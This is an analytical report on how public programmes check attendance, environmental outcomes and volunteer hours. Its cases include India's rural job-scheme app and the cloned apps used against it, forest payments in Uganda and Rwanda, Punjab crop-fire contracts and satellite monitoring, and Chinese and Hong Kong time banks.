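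Buddha argues in The Wire that the July 2025 rules made matters worse by tying the wage to photographs. The scheme pays for completed tasks, so a worker who does half the task earns half the wage. Under the new rules, a worker who finishes the task can lose half or all of the wage if photographs are missing. The photographs are online for 15 days, but few workers have the means to view them, and workers have no easy way to challenge a failed upload.

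Buddha also reports that in the Nallamala forest, in southern India, officials stopped offering work to the Chenchu, an indigenous people, because they feared being liable for wages when the app failed. If so, the attendance data miss this loss, because they cover only people who were given work. Buddha campaigns against the app, and the ministry has an interest in defending it. Neither gives a count of the people affected. Still, if a program withholds pay when an upload fails, some workers in villages with poor reception will almost certainly lose wages they have earned.

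### Duplicate faces and cloned apps

The new law added face authentication to the photographs. This should have stopped supervisors from submitting a photograph of a bush as proof of a crew's attendance, but false entries continued. Andhrajyothy's *‘ఉపాధి’ హాజరు యాప్‌ దుర్వినియోగం* (2026) reports that in July 2026, just as the new law took effect, the Andhra Pradesh government was investigating misuse of the app under the old scheme, in an inquiry covering 1,728 muster rolls.

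A larger case emerged in August in Jaisalmer, a desert district of Rajasthan. According to webindia123, the ministry heard at a meeting on 21 August that the state had about 256,000 cases of duplicate photographs in workers' face authentications, 205,000 of them from Jaisalmer. One village, Pochhina, had almost 60,000, an average of more than 1,100 a day since the scheme began. Five teams of inspectors visited villages in the area and found no workers or sign of work in most places.

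At the national average daily wage of about 283 rupees, 205,000 false days would be worth 58 million rupees, or half that if each day needs two photographs. The actual loss was probably smaller, because officials had rejected many of the entries. But according to the report, some of the money had reached bank accounts, so direct payment did not prevent the fraud.

Hemant Swaroop Mathur, the state official who led the inspection, said investigators suspected that someone had made a cloned app, an unofficial copy that sends false entries to the government's system. Supervisors also reportedly marked attendance from outside the 50-metre zone around the worksite. The investigation was still going on, and neither claim had been confirmed.

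More reports of clones followed in the autumn. On 13 October, Jairam Ramesh, a leader of the opposition Congress party, shared a media report about a clone that could mark large numbers of people present from stored photographs, and accused the government of "state-sponsored plunder", according to The New Indian Express' *Attacking poor's rights while invoking Lord Ram* (2026). webindia123's *How much sin BJP left to commit in name of Ram?* (2026) reported his claim in November that such cases had surfaced in the Gorakhpur and Sant Kabir Nagar districts of Uttar Pradesh. Nothing in these reports supports his charge that the government sponsored the fraud, but Jagran's *VB G-Ram G में फर्जीवाड़े का नया तरीका!* (2026) also reported cases of clones in Ghazipur, Chandauli and other districts of the same state in late November. Rampur district had found none, though it had tightened its monitoring.

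The ministry launched a more secure version of the app on 23 October, with help from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, according to Odisha Diary's *Shri Shivraj Singh Chouhan Launches Enhanced NMMS App Version* (2026). It uses AI to verify faces, checks that the camera is pointing at a live person, and includes protections against cloning and tampering. A separate AI system looks for repeated or suspicious photographs. Jagran's *अब नहीं मारी जाएगी असली मजदूरों की हक की कमाई* (2026) reports that officials hold back wage lists and payment orders until someone has verified the entries. It is too early to judge the new version, because the November reports do not establish whether the false entries came before or after its launch.

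Holding back the wage list is probably the most useful of these changes. The other protections mostly work on a phone controlled by the supervisor they are meant to restrain. A check run on the government's computers is harder for the supervisor to tamper with and can compare photographs from thousands of villages at once.

It will also delay some honest people's wages. The new scheme recorded about 317 million person-days in its first twelve weeks. If the system wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would hold up pay for 317,000 days of real work, more than all the duplicates found in Rajasthan. Under the new law, AI is supposed only to identify possible irregularities, while officials make the decisions, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026). That protects workers only if officials have time to review flagged entries before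 the 15-day wage deadline.

### Real people beside a hole they did not dig

Even a perfect attendance app can't show that anyone worked. A group of villagers in Gambhirpur, Bihar, spent months trying to get work under the scheme and finally received a job digging a field. An excavator dug it the night before they arrived. Officials photographed the villagers at the site for the app and sent them away, and none of them was paid, one of the villagers told BOOM.

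That photograph could pass every check in the October version, because the faces belong to registered workers, the people are alive and present, the picture is new, and the phone is in the right place. A better camera would not have revealed that the claim was false.

Measuring the work complements attendance checks. An engineer who measures the hole can catch a supervisor who claims wages for digging that nobody did. Inspectors in Jaisalmer caught this kind of fraud by looking for the works. But measurement would not have helped in Gambhirpur, where the hole was real. Someone would have had to ask the villagers what they did and what they were paid, preferably without the officials present.

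Each of these checks therefore helps detect a different false claim. A photograph can show that workers came, a measurement can show that a job exists, and an interview can show that the workers did the job and received the wage. Interviews are the most informative and expensive check, so a program can't interview everyone. A few interviews at randomly chosen worksites, within days of the work, would probably expose more false claims than a second photograph of every crew. Social audits can do some of this interviewing if they happen soon enough.

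Attendance is a better metric when being there is a large part of the job, as it is for teachers, who will probably teach something if they come to school. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) studied schools run by a charity in India, where teachers proved their attendance with time-stamped photographs and their pay depended on it. According to a summary by Muralidharan and colleagues, teachers came more often and pupils' test scores rose. The scores matter because teachers could have turned up for the photograph and ignored the class. Attendance is a weaker measure for a public works crew at a pond that is already finished, because the crew has nothing left to dig.

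### Who can excuse an absence

Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) studied a similar attempt to monitor nurses in India. A charity led the pilot, then the government took over, and people with an interest in the old arrangement undermined the monitoring. Health officials granted the nurses exemptions, so exempted absences no longer counted as absences. Officials could remove the consequences this way without anyone faking a photograph or breaking a machine, even if the monitoring still recorded absences accurately.

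Muralidharan and colleagues point out that Andhra Pradesh's government ran the smartcard system itself, on a huge scale, and still reduced leakage. Local officials tried to delay the project and influence the choice of agents, but senior officials gave it staff and attention for years. Bihar's reform also worked until the officials who were losing money persuaded the state to stop it. A check's success seems to depend less on the technology than on whether the people it restrains can get it stopped.

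The attendance app has exemptions too, and they cover a lot of work. The Ministry of Rural Development's *National Mobile Monitoring Software* (2025), another answer to parliament, reports that 95 percent of attendance is marked through the app. If the other 5 percent held for the whole of 2025-26, it would be about 114 million person-days. Abolishing exemptions would hurt crews in places without a signal. But the ministry has moved the power to grant them from the district down to the subdistrict, which is quicker for workers but also puts that power closer to the officials who might misuse it.

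A sensible compromise would be to pay exempted workers on time and publish how many exemptions each official grants, with the reason for each. Someone from outside the subdistrict could then interview a random sample of the workers. An official who exempts ten times as many crews as a colleague with equally bad reception should be investigated.

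## Checking environmental results: forests and crop fires

Ecosystem payments are often easier to check than public works, because an inspector can go back to a forest, while a worker's attendance leaves little trace after the day ends. But some environmental evidence disappears quickly. A farmer who burns a field of straw can plough it within days, and it then looks much like a field that never burned.

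### What each check can miss

| Method | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Stumps, ash, snares and other traces | Anything off the inspector's route or after the visit |
| Satellite image of tree cover | Tree crowns from above | Small trees cut beneath larger ones, and land under cloud |
| Satellite fire detection | Heat at the moment the satellite passes | Fires that start and go out between passes |
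| Tree-survival count | Seedlings alive on the day | Whether they grow up, and whether the owner would have planted them anyway |

A satellite image shows only the top of the canopy, so the map of tree cover stays the same if an owner cuts a young tree beneath a larger one. Someone on foot can find the stump. Coarse images also hide the loss of full-grown trees. One pixel from Landsat, a US government satellite system, covers 900 square metres, so felling a single tree barely changes it.

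A program that checks only enrolled land also misses clearing that shifts elsewhere. The owner may clear other land, as in Mexico, or a neighbour may cut more trees to supply the same timber dealer. To find this displacement, the program needs images of unenrolled land too.

### Uganda: stumps on the ground and crowns from above

*Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2016) tested forest payments in 121 villages in western Uganda, where owners were cutting private forest for timber, charcoal and farmland. In each subcounty, a local leader drew one of two lists of villages from a bin. The 60 villages on the lists drawn got the program and the other 61 did not. The study covered 1,099 forest owners.

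A Ugandan conservation charity ran the program from 2011 to 2013. It offered forest owners 70,000 shillings ($28) a year per hectare if they conserved all their forest. They could not cut trees with trunks 10 to 50 centimetres across and could take only a few larger ones, but they could cut saplings for home use and gather fallen wood. The average owner had two hectares, and so could earn $56 a year, about 16 percent of the median household's income.

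The charity's monitors visited every month or two to look for fresh stumps. These visits cost $88 per enrolled owner over the two years, while the average enrolled owner received $113. The program spent 78 cents on monitoring for every dollar it paid to owners. The trial villages were far apart, and a program with villages closer together could probably monitor them for less.

Only 32 percent of eligible owners enrolled. Most of the others had not heard of the program, did not understand it, or missed the sign-up day. Some feared the contract was a trick to take their land. Those who enrolled earned about 80 percent of the money available to them.

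The researchers bought satellite images to measure the effect instead of relying on the monitors' reports. Each pixel was 2.4 metres across, smaller than the crown of a typical mature tree. They compared all the owners in the two groups, including those who had not enrolled. Tree cover fell by 7 to 10 percent in the villages without the program and by 2 to 5 percent in the villages with it, depending on the estimation method. The difference was about 0.27 hectares of trees per eligible owner.

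The effect is surprisingly large for a program that two-thirds of owners never joined. Jayachandran and colleagues infer that the owners who enrolled would otherwise have cleared more than the average owner, which is the opposite of the usual worry about additionality. Another 46 owners said in the survey that they were in the program, but the charity had no record of them, so some may have spared trees for a payment that never came. The estimate is also imprecise, so the true effect could be smaller.

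At $23 a square kilometre, the two sets of high-resolution images cost about $113,000, more than five times what the program paid the owners in the study. Clouds also hid all the land around 98 owners' homes and part of the land around many others. Clouds covered both groups alike, so this doesn't bias the comparison, but a program that based payment on images alone would have had no basis for paying or refusing those 98 people.

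The images also could not show how many replanted trees were alive. Owners could earn the same rate for replanting up to two hectares if the seedlings survived. The researchers assume that a two-year-old tree's crown covers at most five square metres, which is less than one pixel, so somebody had to count the trees on the ground. In the program villages, an average of only ten survived per owner.

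### Did the cutting move elsewhere?

The researchers had no maps of the owners' land, so they drew a circle around each home with twice the area the owner reported. If an owner had shifted tree cutting to just outside their land, the circle would usually have included it.

They then measured forest across each whole village. If owners had moved their cutting onto other people's land, the village should have gained less forest than its forest owners did. With about 12 owners per village gaining 0.27 hectares each, the expected gain without displacement was 3.3 hectares, and the measured gain was 4.3 hectares. The village estimate is much less precise than the one for individual owners and could hide some displacement, but it shows no sign of any.

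Villages near government forest reserves showed no evidence of extra cutting in the reserves. Among the villages without the program, those close to program villages lost no more trees than those farther away, and timber dealers did not visit them more often than they visited program villages. But western Uganda sells timber into a national market, so the program could have caused a little more cutting in hundreds of other places, and none of these tests would have detected it.

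The program did burden neighbours in one way. Owners patrolled their land more and became about a third less likely to let other people gather firewood there, although the contract allowed it. Landless villagers probably lost the most, and satellite images of tree cover do not show that loss.

Jayachandran and colleagues estimate that a scaled-up program would cost $0.57 in total per tonne of carbon dioxide, including $0.25 paid to the owners. This assumes monitors could visit twice as many owners a day as they did in the trial. The total would be about $0.66 at the trial's monitoring costs.

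These tonnes are delayed emissions, because owners could start cutting again when the payments stopped. The climate benefit would be about twice the cost if owners took four years to catch up on the postponed clearing, but only 70 percent of the cost if they caught up immediately. The final images were taken while the program was still running, so they can't show which happened.

### Punjab: paying part of the money first

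Farmers in Punjab, in north-west India, have little time between harvesting rice and sowing wheat, and burning the leftover straw is the cheapest way to clear a field. The smoke drifts towards Delhi. *Money (Not) to Burn* (Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 trial of paying farmers not to burn, which involved 1,668 farmers in 171 villages.

In 58 villages, the ordinary contract paid farmers after an inspector confirmed that they had burned nothing. It paid 800 rupees an acre in some of these villages and 1,600 in others. In another 62 villages, farmers received a quarter or half of an 800-rupee payment within days of signing and kept it whatever they did. They got the rest only if they passed the inspection. The remaining 51 villages had no contract.

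Under an ordinary contract, the farmer has to spend money before being paid. Renting a baler, which bundles the straw for removal, cost around 1,000 rupees an acre. A farmer who thinks there is an even chance of being cheated will value a promise of 800 rupees at about 400. Before the trial, only 13 percent of the farmers said they entirely trusted the government, and 7 percent trusted non-governmental organisations. Fewer than half had 5,000 rupees in savings, roughly the price of baling a typical farmer's five acres.

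Inspectors had only a few days to check a plot for burning. Farmers could still burn the straw until they cleared it, and few signs of a fire would remain after ploughing. The contract therefore required farmers to call the project after clearing the straw and at least four days before sowing. Inspectors walked onto every plot and looked for ash, scorched roots and burnt weeds along the edges. A farmer with even one burned plot lost the whole conditional payment.

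About 72 percent of farmers in each group signed, but few complied. Under the ordinary contract, 8.5 percent called an inspector and passed. With part of the money up front, 18 percent did, even though they had less to gain from complying. Doubling the ordinary payment to 1,600 rupees did not raise compliance to the level of either contract with an advance, although the trial was too small to compare individual contracts reliably.

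A farmer who never called might still have left the straw unburned, so the researchers also needed a measure that covered everyone. They combined sharp, frequent satellite images with others that included infrared data, which help distinguish burnt ground. They trained a model on 681 plots that staff had visited, and it classified 82 percent of plots correctly.

By this measure, farmers who were offered an advance were 8 percentage points more likely to leave all their plots unburned than farmers with no contract. The ordinary contract had no detectable effect. Farmers who earned its payments apparently would not have burned anyway, so the inspectors correctly verified results that the payments did not cause. The difference between the two contracts is less certain in the satellite data than in the inspections, since chance alone would produce a gap that large in the satellite data about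 one time in fourteen.

It is clearer that the advance helped than why it helped. Trust is one possible explanation, since farmers offered the advance were 7 percentage points more likely to say they had believed the second payment would come. But farmers who were especially distrustful or short of cash at the start did not respond more strongly to the advance than others did. The advance covered less than half the cost of a baler, so it may have been too small to solve the cash problem.

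Each additional unburned acre cost 4,050 rupees, or $51, because many farmers took the advance and burned anyway. The figure for the ordinary contract was $64, but it is nearly meaningless because it is a small payment divided by an effect that may be zero. Using an earlier study's estimate of deaths from the smoke, Jack and colleagues calculate that the advance contract cost about $4,400 per life saved. The contract would be a good use of public money even if the true cost were several times higher. Most farmers still burned, probably because 800 rupees did not cover the cost of a baler.

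### Fires after the satellites have passed

Punjab's farmers have another reason to hide fires, because a 2015 court judgment banned straw burning and told state governments to fine farmers 2,500 to 15,000 rupees, depending on farm size. India's official fire count relies on two kinds of heat sensor on three NASA satellites, which pass over between 10.30 a.m. and 1.30 p.m., according to Deccan Herald's *Punjab Haryana farmers change stubble burning time window to avoid satellite detection*. The count therefore misses a fire that starts at 4 p.m. and burns out by dark.

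Geostationary satellites stay above a fixed point on the equator, so they can image the same region all day. Hiren Jethva, an atmospheric scientist at Morgan State University, used a South Korean one that collects data every ten minutes and found that most fires now burn between 4 and 6 p.m., according to NASA's *New timing for stubble burning in India*. In earlier years, most had started between 1 and 2 p.m. Scientists at the Indian Space Research Organisation found a similar shift with a European satellite, from a peak at about 1:30 p.m. in 2020 to about 5 p.m. in 2024.

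A third analysis, by the Indian environmental research group iFOREST, found that more than 90 percent of large fires in Punjab in 2024 and 2025 occurred after 3 p.m., compared with 3 percent in 2021 (The Week, *Satellites missing most farm fires in Punjab Haryana*, 2025). In neighbouring Haryana, most large fires had occurred after 3 p.m. since 2019.

The official count had fallen by nearly 90 percent in the two states, and iFOREST attributes most of this to the gap in monitoring. But it also mapped burnt ground, which stays visible after a fire is out, and found that the burnt area really had shrunk, according to NDTV's *Farm Fires Didn't End, They Just Moved To Afternoon*. Jethva's count suggests a less steady improvement, with fewer fires in 2025 than in each year from 2021 to 2023, but more than in 2024.

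Satellite data can show when farmers burn but not why. The Indian space scientists think farmers burn later to avoid detection. One of them, Mehul Pandya, points out in Shaastra's *No smoke without fire* that the daily period of burning has also become shorter. Evasion is the most likely explanation, since it is hard to see why the weather or the harvest would move the peak by three and a half hours in four years. Farmers can learn to do this without knowing anything about orbits, if they notice that neighbours who burn at lunchtime get into trouble and those who burn at five don't. Later fires may also escape the notice of village officials who have gone home for the day.

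In October 2026 the central government told states to watch for burning after 3 p.m. (Hindustan Times, *Centre issues instructions for states to monitor stubble burning after 3pm*, 2026). By 1 December, Punjab had logged 7,206 fires for the year, 41 percent more than in 2025 (Hindustan Times, *Punjab logs highest number of farm fires with 41% hike*, 2026). Farmers may have burned more, or officials may have detected fires they used to miss. The same article reports that the count in Madhya Pradesh, in central India, fell from 17,067 to 6,895. Farmers there may have burned less, or they too may have started burning later in the day.

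The Hindustan Times editorial *Correct count of farm fires needed* (2026) complains that officials now judge success by the number of fires instead of the scale of burning. The area burned would be a better metric, because a farmer can't reduce it by waiting until evening to burn. But it has to be measured before ploughing removes the evidence, and sharp images may be several days apart.

The farmers in these counts are mostly trying to avoid a fine rather than earn a payment, which affects which checks will work. Under the ban, officials have to prove that a farmer burned, so a lack of evidence helps the farmer. Under the contract in the Punjab trial, farmers were paid only after showing an inspector an unburned field. Burning at 5 p.m. would not have helped them, because the ash would still have been there. But a government that paid every farmer whose land was absent from the midday fire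 count would reward evening burning.

Because farmers had to supply the evidence, those who kept the contract but forgot to call, or called too late, got nothing. The project reduced this risk by reminding farmers, and a national program would need to do the same.

### Rwanda: the same monitoring without the money

As with Sweden's wolverine payments, some of the effect credited to the money may come from the monitoring. Martin, Gross-Camp and colleagues (2014) could examine this in *Measuring effectiveness, efficiency and equity in an experimental Payments for Ecosystem Services* because they also monitored communities that received no money. The trial covered eight cells (groups of villages) beside Nyungwe National Park in Rwanda. Four cells could earn up to $25 per household a year for reducing snares, tree cutting and mining in the park and for planting trees outside it. The other four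 got the same patrols without payment.

About every four months, six people walked the forest trails near each cell for a week, recording snares and cut trees. Payment depended on the whole community's result because nobody could tell which household had set a snare. The communities split 68 percent of the money equally among households and kept the rest for joint projects.

Snares and cut trees declined at a similar rate in the paid and unpaid cells. Monitoring the forest cost about $3,100 per cell and household surveys another $6,800, while payments cost $23,110 per cell each year. On these figures, monitoring alone produced a similar short-term improvement for much less money.

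The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The researchers had deliberately chosen one of the four paid cells, and the paid cells had about 60 percent fewer snares and cut trees than the unpaid ones throughout. The park rangers' records showed no clear decline in the unpaid cells, though illegal activity across the whole park rose slightly. Some people in the unpaid cells also said that hoping to join the scheme later had helped reduce illegal activity.

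Monitoring may also have been cheap because people were afraid. Residents often mistook the survey team for park staff. Of 58 people in unpaid cells who named the main reason for the decline, 29 chose park guards, and some described guards beating or shooting people caught in the park. The accounts of the trial include the monitors' costs but not the harm behind this fear. Patrols alone shouldn't be expected to produce the same result in a program whose inspectors have no such reputation.

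People in the paid cells more often credited the improvement to the payment scheme, education and a say in decisions. That could matter after the payments end, a period that a two-year cost comparison leaves out.

### Monitoring without penalties

A 2018 review by Wunder and colleagues, *From principles to practice in paying for nature's services*, found that many payment schemes monitor participants but seldom penalise those who break the terms. In Mexico, for example, people who break their contracts still receive partial payments. Economists call a payment conditional if the recipient loses it by not complying. If penalties are seldom enforced, a payment that is conditional under the contract can be close to a gift.

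Administrators have understandable reasons not to fine participants or recover payments. Jack and colleagues blame weak enforcement of the burning ban partly on Punjab's powerful farm lobby. The state's politicians would lose votes by fining farmers, and many of the people who would breathe cleaner air live in other states. Recovering money is also hard when participants are poor, which is why the Punjab contract let farmers keep the advance.

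Officials may also doubt their evidence. Suppose a payment program used the Punjab satellite model, and the model wrongly classified 18 percent of unburned plots as burned. If the errors were independent, a farmer with two unburned plots would have about a one-in-three chance of losing the payment. An official who knows this will be reluctant to penalise anyone, including farmers who did burn. Inspecting doubtful fields before withholding money would help, if inspectors could arrive before ploughing removed the evidence.

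An agency may also pay despite a small breach to protect its own reputation. If it refuses, it has to report a failure to its funder and may lose a participant, whereas paying causes no immediate trouble.

Leniency quickly weakens the incentive to comply. In Uganda, a large timber tree sold for $20 to $40, and the average owner stood to lose $56 a year by breaking the contract. If monitors found every stump and the charity always withheld the money, cutting one forbidden tree would lose the owner more than it earned. If the charity withheld the money in only one case in five, the expected loss would be about $11, and the owner would do better to sell the tree. More frequent patrols would not help, because the monitors in this example already find every stump.

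The real program was stricter than that. Some owners who broke the contract received nothing, others received part of the money, and those who did not comply could not rejoin. Jayachandran and colleagues still warn that the program's effect might fade if it ran longer and owners learned that the monitoring was imperfect.

Many officials will avoid withholding an owner's entire payment over one felled tree. A smaller deduction, fixed in advance and applied every time, would probably deter more cutting than a severe penalty that officials usually waive. But the deduction has to exceed what the owner earns from the breach, or owners will cut anyway and accept the loss. Programs should also publish how many breaches they found and how many payments they reduced, because funders can't tell from the number of inspections alone whether owners lose money when they break the contract.

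## Time banks: records kept by giver and receiver

Most of the checks described so far need an inspector, because the people who benefit from the work don't pay for it and have little reason to dispute a false record. A time bank gives them a reason, because in the design that Edgar Cahn proposed in the 1980s, the bank takes each hour's credit from the account of the person who received the help. *论时间银行互助养老模式的信用风险及纾解* (Liu and Guo, 2024) traces the idea further back, to Mizushima Teruko's volunteer labour bank in Japan.

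Since every hour counts equally, the two members only have to agree on how long the job took, and their interests conflict on that point. If a gardener claims three hours for two hours' work, the extra hour comes out of the account of the neighbour, who probably noticed when the gardener left.

### Twenty false hours

This check seems to fail when the giver and receiver are friends who agree to lie. Suppose Ana and Ben each start with no credits at a time bank. Ana records ten hours of gardening for Ben, and Ben records ten hours of cooking for Ana, but neither did any of the work.

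| | Ana's balance | Ben's balance | Hours Ana has given | Hours Ben has given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After Ana's false entry | +10 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| After Ben's false entry | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Neither Ana nor Ben can buy more help than before, and the same would be true if they had each recorded a thousand hours. If they had stopped after Ana's entry, she would have ten credits to spend, but Ben would owe ten hours of work.

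That protects the other members only if Ben works off his debt. A bank where everyone starts at zero has to let some members go below zero, because somebody must receive the first hour of help. Ben could run up a debt and leave, and Ana would spend credits that nobody will make up for with work. If each new member can borrow five hours, Ana could also invent ten members and collect 50 credits from them.

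Suppose the local council offers a £5 voucher for every ten hours a member gives, to encourage volunteering. Ana and Ben each earn a voucher from their false entries. Their balances are still zero, so they can do the same next week. The council is rewarding gross hours, the total each member has given, without subtracting the hours of help they received.

Software could flag pairs of members who record equal hours for each other, but honest friends do this too. Three members could also avoid the flag by recording hours in a ring, with Ana helping Ben, Ben helping Carol and Carol helping Ana. The council could instead reward members' balances, which always add up to zero across the bank. But members would then lose money by asking for help, and a time bank can't work unless people ask.

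### Credits that cost no member anything

China's city schemes differ from Cahn's design in ways that weaken the receiver's check on the records. A volunteer typically helps an older person now and expects to use the credits in old age. Many people who need help today have never earned a credit, so officials issue them credits.

In Nanjing, in eastern China, a city fund pays on a large scale for time-bank hours issued to priority groups of older people living alone. Peking University's 2021 survey of 54 Chinese time banks, supported by the Chinese Red Cross Foundation, reports that the fund's money comes from the welfare lottery and donations. A resident who confirms a visit that never happened gives up an hour of free help, but this is no real loss if they would not have used the hour.

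Nanjing also rewards gross hours. A 2022 notice from the municipal government office, *关于进一步完善我市养老服务“时间银行”体系建设的通知*, ranks volunteers from one to five stars, at 100, 300, 600, 1,000 and 1,500 hours. Each star adds four points to an application for local household registration, the official residence status that migrants to the city often want. Volunteers with enough hours can also get free or cheaper public transport and park visits, and older volunteers with at least three stars get priority for places at public colleges for the elderly. No other member gives up a credit for any of these rewards, so the incentive resembles the council's voucher, though the reward is more valuable.

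Nansha, a district of Guangzhou in southern China, keeps stricter records. According to the Peking University survey, an hour of help normally earns 12 coins. The operator always holds 1.9 yuan in a bank account for each coin, so an hour is worth about 23 yuan. The platform moves coins from the receiver to the giver only after both are satisfied.

But the coins originally come from government money, and members can spend them on goods in an online shop. A resident with subsidised coins could pay a friend for a visit that never happened, and the friend could buy groceries with them. The coins would still match the deposit. The district also assesses Communist Party members and branches partly on their hours of service. Members often return the coins they earn or give them to people in need. A branch that recorded a false afternoon of service and returned the coins would get credit for the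 hours without anyone losing coins.

The scarcest reward is a care-home place in Beijing, which requires 10,000 coins. Du's *How time banking programs enrich elderly care choices in China* dates the launch of the city's program to June 2022. At one coin an hour, a volunteer would have had to average about 43 hours of care a week since the launch to have earned 10,000 coins by now. Any account that has already reached that total deserves a close look, although there could be an innocent explanation, such as several relatives saving for one grandmother.

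Administrators can also record hours on a member's behalf. *Progress exchanges (volunteering & timebanking)*, a help page from the software company Made Open, explains how. This helps members who don't use a computer, but an entry can then appear without the giver or receiver making it. In Shaoxing, near Hangzhou, the Peking University survey found social workers who set the length of an activity in advance and stamped volunteers' passbooks afterwards. A visit scheduled for two hours would presumably still earn two hours if it ended after 80 minutes.

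### Who joins, and whether credits change what they do

Evaluations of time banks have mostly measured whether people take part, and few have good comparison groups. A 2020 systematic review by Lee and colleagues, cited in *Promoting Late-Life Volunteering With Timebanking* (Lu, Chui and colleagues, 2024), found little high-quality research on whether time banks increase volunteering. Much of the earlier work is small case studies and local evaluations. Gill Seyfang's 2005 research in Britain was qualitative, and Ed Collom's 2008 study of an American time bank provides only preliminary evidence that members volunteer more. It is hard to tell from such studies whether a time bank makes people more helpful or attracts people who were already helpful.

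Lu and colleagues made a better comparison in Hong Kong. They recruited people aged 50 and over through community centres in six districts. Volunteers in three districts earned a credit for each hour, while those in the other three did similar work without credits. After a year, the researchers had complete results for 116 people with credits and 114 without. Both groups started at about 1.8 hours a week, and the group with credits increased its volunteering by 1.37 hours a week more than the other group. This estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 2.5 hours.

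Credits did not increase the share of people who volunteered, which may be partly because about two-thirds of the group with credits were already volunteering at the start. The researchers assigned whole districts rather than randomly assigning individuals, and 35 percent of recruits in the credit districts dropped out, compared with 25 percent elsewhere. If the people who left were less enthusiastic, the credits will look more effective than they were.

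The Hong Kong scheme was closer to the council's vouchers than to Cahn's time bank. Charities and social enterprises supplied the rewards, such as day trips and restaurant coupons, at HK$20 (about $2.60) a credit, and earning a credit didn't reduce anyone else's balance. Volunteers logged their program hours in an app and reported their other volunteering in surveys, so some of the increase could be overreporting, though the incentive to lie was small because the extra 1.37 hours were worth less than $4 a week.

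The Nansha platform has far more data but no comparison group. By the end of 2021 it had 105,810 members, who had completed 89,576 of the 139,386 requests posted. That is less than one completed request per member in eight years. *Examining the role of intrinsic and extrinsic cues from service requirement narratives* (2024) analysed 12,399 of the requests, which offered an average of 36.9 coins for 2.9 hours. Volunteers completed 76 percent of them. Requests were more likely to succeed if they offered more coins and less likely if the job was longer, so at least some members care about how many coins they earn.

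Requests that mentioned company or conversation were also completed more often, while those that focused on illness and hardship were completed less often. "Completed" is the platform's own label, so a visit that never happened would count as a success if it was marked completed. The researchers started with 21,969 requests and removed those with duplicate, very short or incomplete descriptions, along with some that were not public. Removing duplicates makes sense in a study of wording, but an auditor might want to check them first. Most are probably honest, since someone who needs a weekly visit may post the same request every week.

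Hongqiao, a Shanghai subdistrict where nearly four in ten residents are over 60, struggled to find members. Sixth Tone's *Who Will Care for China’s Aging Population?* reports that it had only 164 members two years after its trial began in 2019. Officials gave free coins to residents over 75 and created jobs for younger retirees, including one helping people use gym machines. The 71-year-old who took that job had earned dozens of coins and had no plan for spending them.

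### Why there are so few reports of fraud

There is very little direct evidence about fraud in time banks. The Peking University survey's chapter on problems covers weak management, unreliable funding and poor technology, but reports no cases of false hours. Liu and Guo discuss the risk that people will distrust the credits or be unable to redeem them, and mention that some members choose easier tasks, but give no examples of invented tasks. Zhang (2021), in *Facilitate the Building of “Time Banks” to Encourage the Integrated Development*, a report from a Chinese government research centre, lists weak supervision among the problems without estimating its effects.

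China's banking regulator has warned of deception involving time banks. According to China Development Brief's *Authorities warn about ‘time banks’*, some websites falsely announced that a "China Time Bank" would be listed on the stock market, and some apps claimed that time banks were making investments to support elderly care. These are ordinary investment scams that use a trusted name, and they are not evidence of whether members invent hours.

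False hours are seldom worth much, which may explain the silence. Yike, a Beijing organisation in the Peking University survey, lets volunteers spend each hour as one yuan in partner shops, so a false eight-hour day would buy about eight yuan of goods. In a small time bank, false credits buy only help from neighbours, and many members don't use the credits they already have. This explanation is convincing for such schemes, but not where the reward is household registration, as in Nanjing, or a care-home place, as in Beijing.

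Members may also behave well because they know each other. A volunteer who claims credit for a visit that never happened may later meet the neighbour they claimed to have visited. But knowing each other also makes collusion easier, because people are more willing to sign a false record for a friend than for a stranger, as teachers in Mumbai did for favoured pupils. In an ordinary time bank, the friend who signs loses credits, which limits the damage. Where the credits are free or the reward depends on gross hours, friendship may encourage more false claims than it prevents.

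There may also be fraud that nobody has looked for. Nanjing's government clearly considers it a risk. Its 2022 notice requires city and district officials to spot-check whether visits took place, and to compare the time bank's orders with visits that the city already subsidises through home care. Officials must take back hours issued for visits that didn't happen, and can freeze or close the accounts of people who fake visits. These rules don't show how many false orders officials found.

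Low stakes and the deduction from the receiver's balance are probably enough to explain the lack of reported fraud in small time banks. The lack of reports is weak evidence of honesty in the city schemes, since in many places fraud in court-ordered service was discovered only after somebody called the charity named on the form.

### Favours nobody records and credits nobody spends

Small time banks more often have the opposite problem, in which real help goes unrecorded. A member who waters a friend's plants may feel petty recording it, and the friend may prefer to return the favour directly. The ledger then understates how much members help each other. This does little harm unless a funder judges the bank by its recorded hours, which gives the coordinator a reason to start rewarding members for recording hours.

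Even when people record their hours, they may not use them. In Wuling, a village in Henan province, members had deposited more than 9,000 hours by 2021 and withdrawn 4,800. According to the Peking University survey, villagers cared more about giving than receiving. Some volunteers in Hong Kong told researchers they didn't claim rewards because even asking how to do so made them feel greedy. Others wanted to volunteer without reward or couldn't use the app. Only 25 of the 116 people in the credit group claimed a reward for their own use.

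By July 2021, Nanjing's time bank had recorded 124,416 hours stored and 121,623 redeemed. Volunteers can redeem hours only from the age of 60, and more than 40 percent of them are young people, according to Du. Most of the redeemed hours are therefore probably ones the city issued to older residents. If so, the two totals are close because they record the same visits, once for the giver and once for the receiver, and they don't show that volunteers are using the hours they saved.

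Unspent credits can also push a time bank towards designs that are easier to game. Suppose 20 members of a 100-member bank each save 30 credits. The other 80 must then owe a total of 600 hours. Some will reach their borrowing limit and stop asking for help, which leaves the savers with fewer people to help. The bank can revive exchanges by issuing free credits, as Hongqiao did, or by letting members spend their savings on outside rewards, but either remedy gives the receiver less reason to care whether an entry is true.

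Free credits also add to what the scheme will owe later. Hongqiao's officials capped what a member could earn in a day because they feared there would be too few younger volunteers to redeem the coins. In a Tianjin survey that Liu and Guo cite, 64 of the 88 people who didn't want to join a time bank had a similar fear, that the return wouldn't match their effort.

### Thousands of strangers and a city budget

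The deduction from the receiver's account works as well with a million members as with fifty, provided that each account belongs to a real person who will repay any debt. This is harder to confirm as membership grows. A coordinator in a small town may have met every member, but an online platform needs identity checks and a low borrowing limit to stop people from inventing members. Anonymous accounts would be a bad idea because someone could abandon a debt and rejoin under another name.

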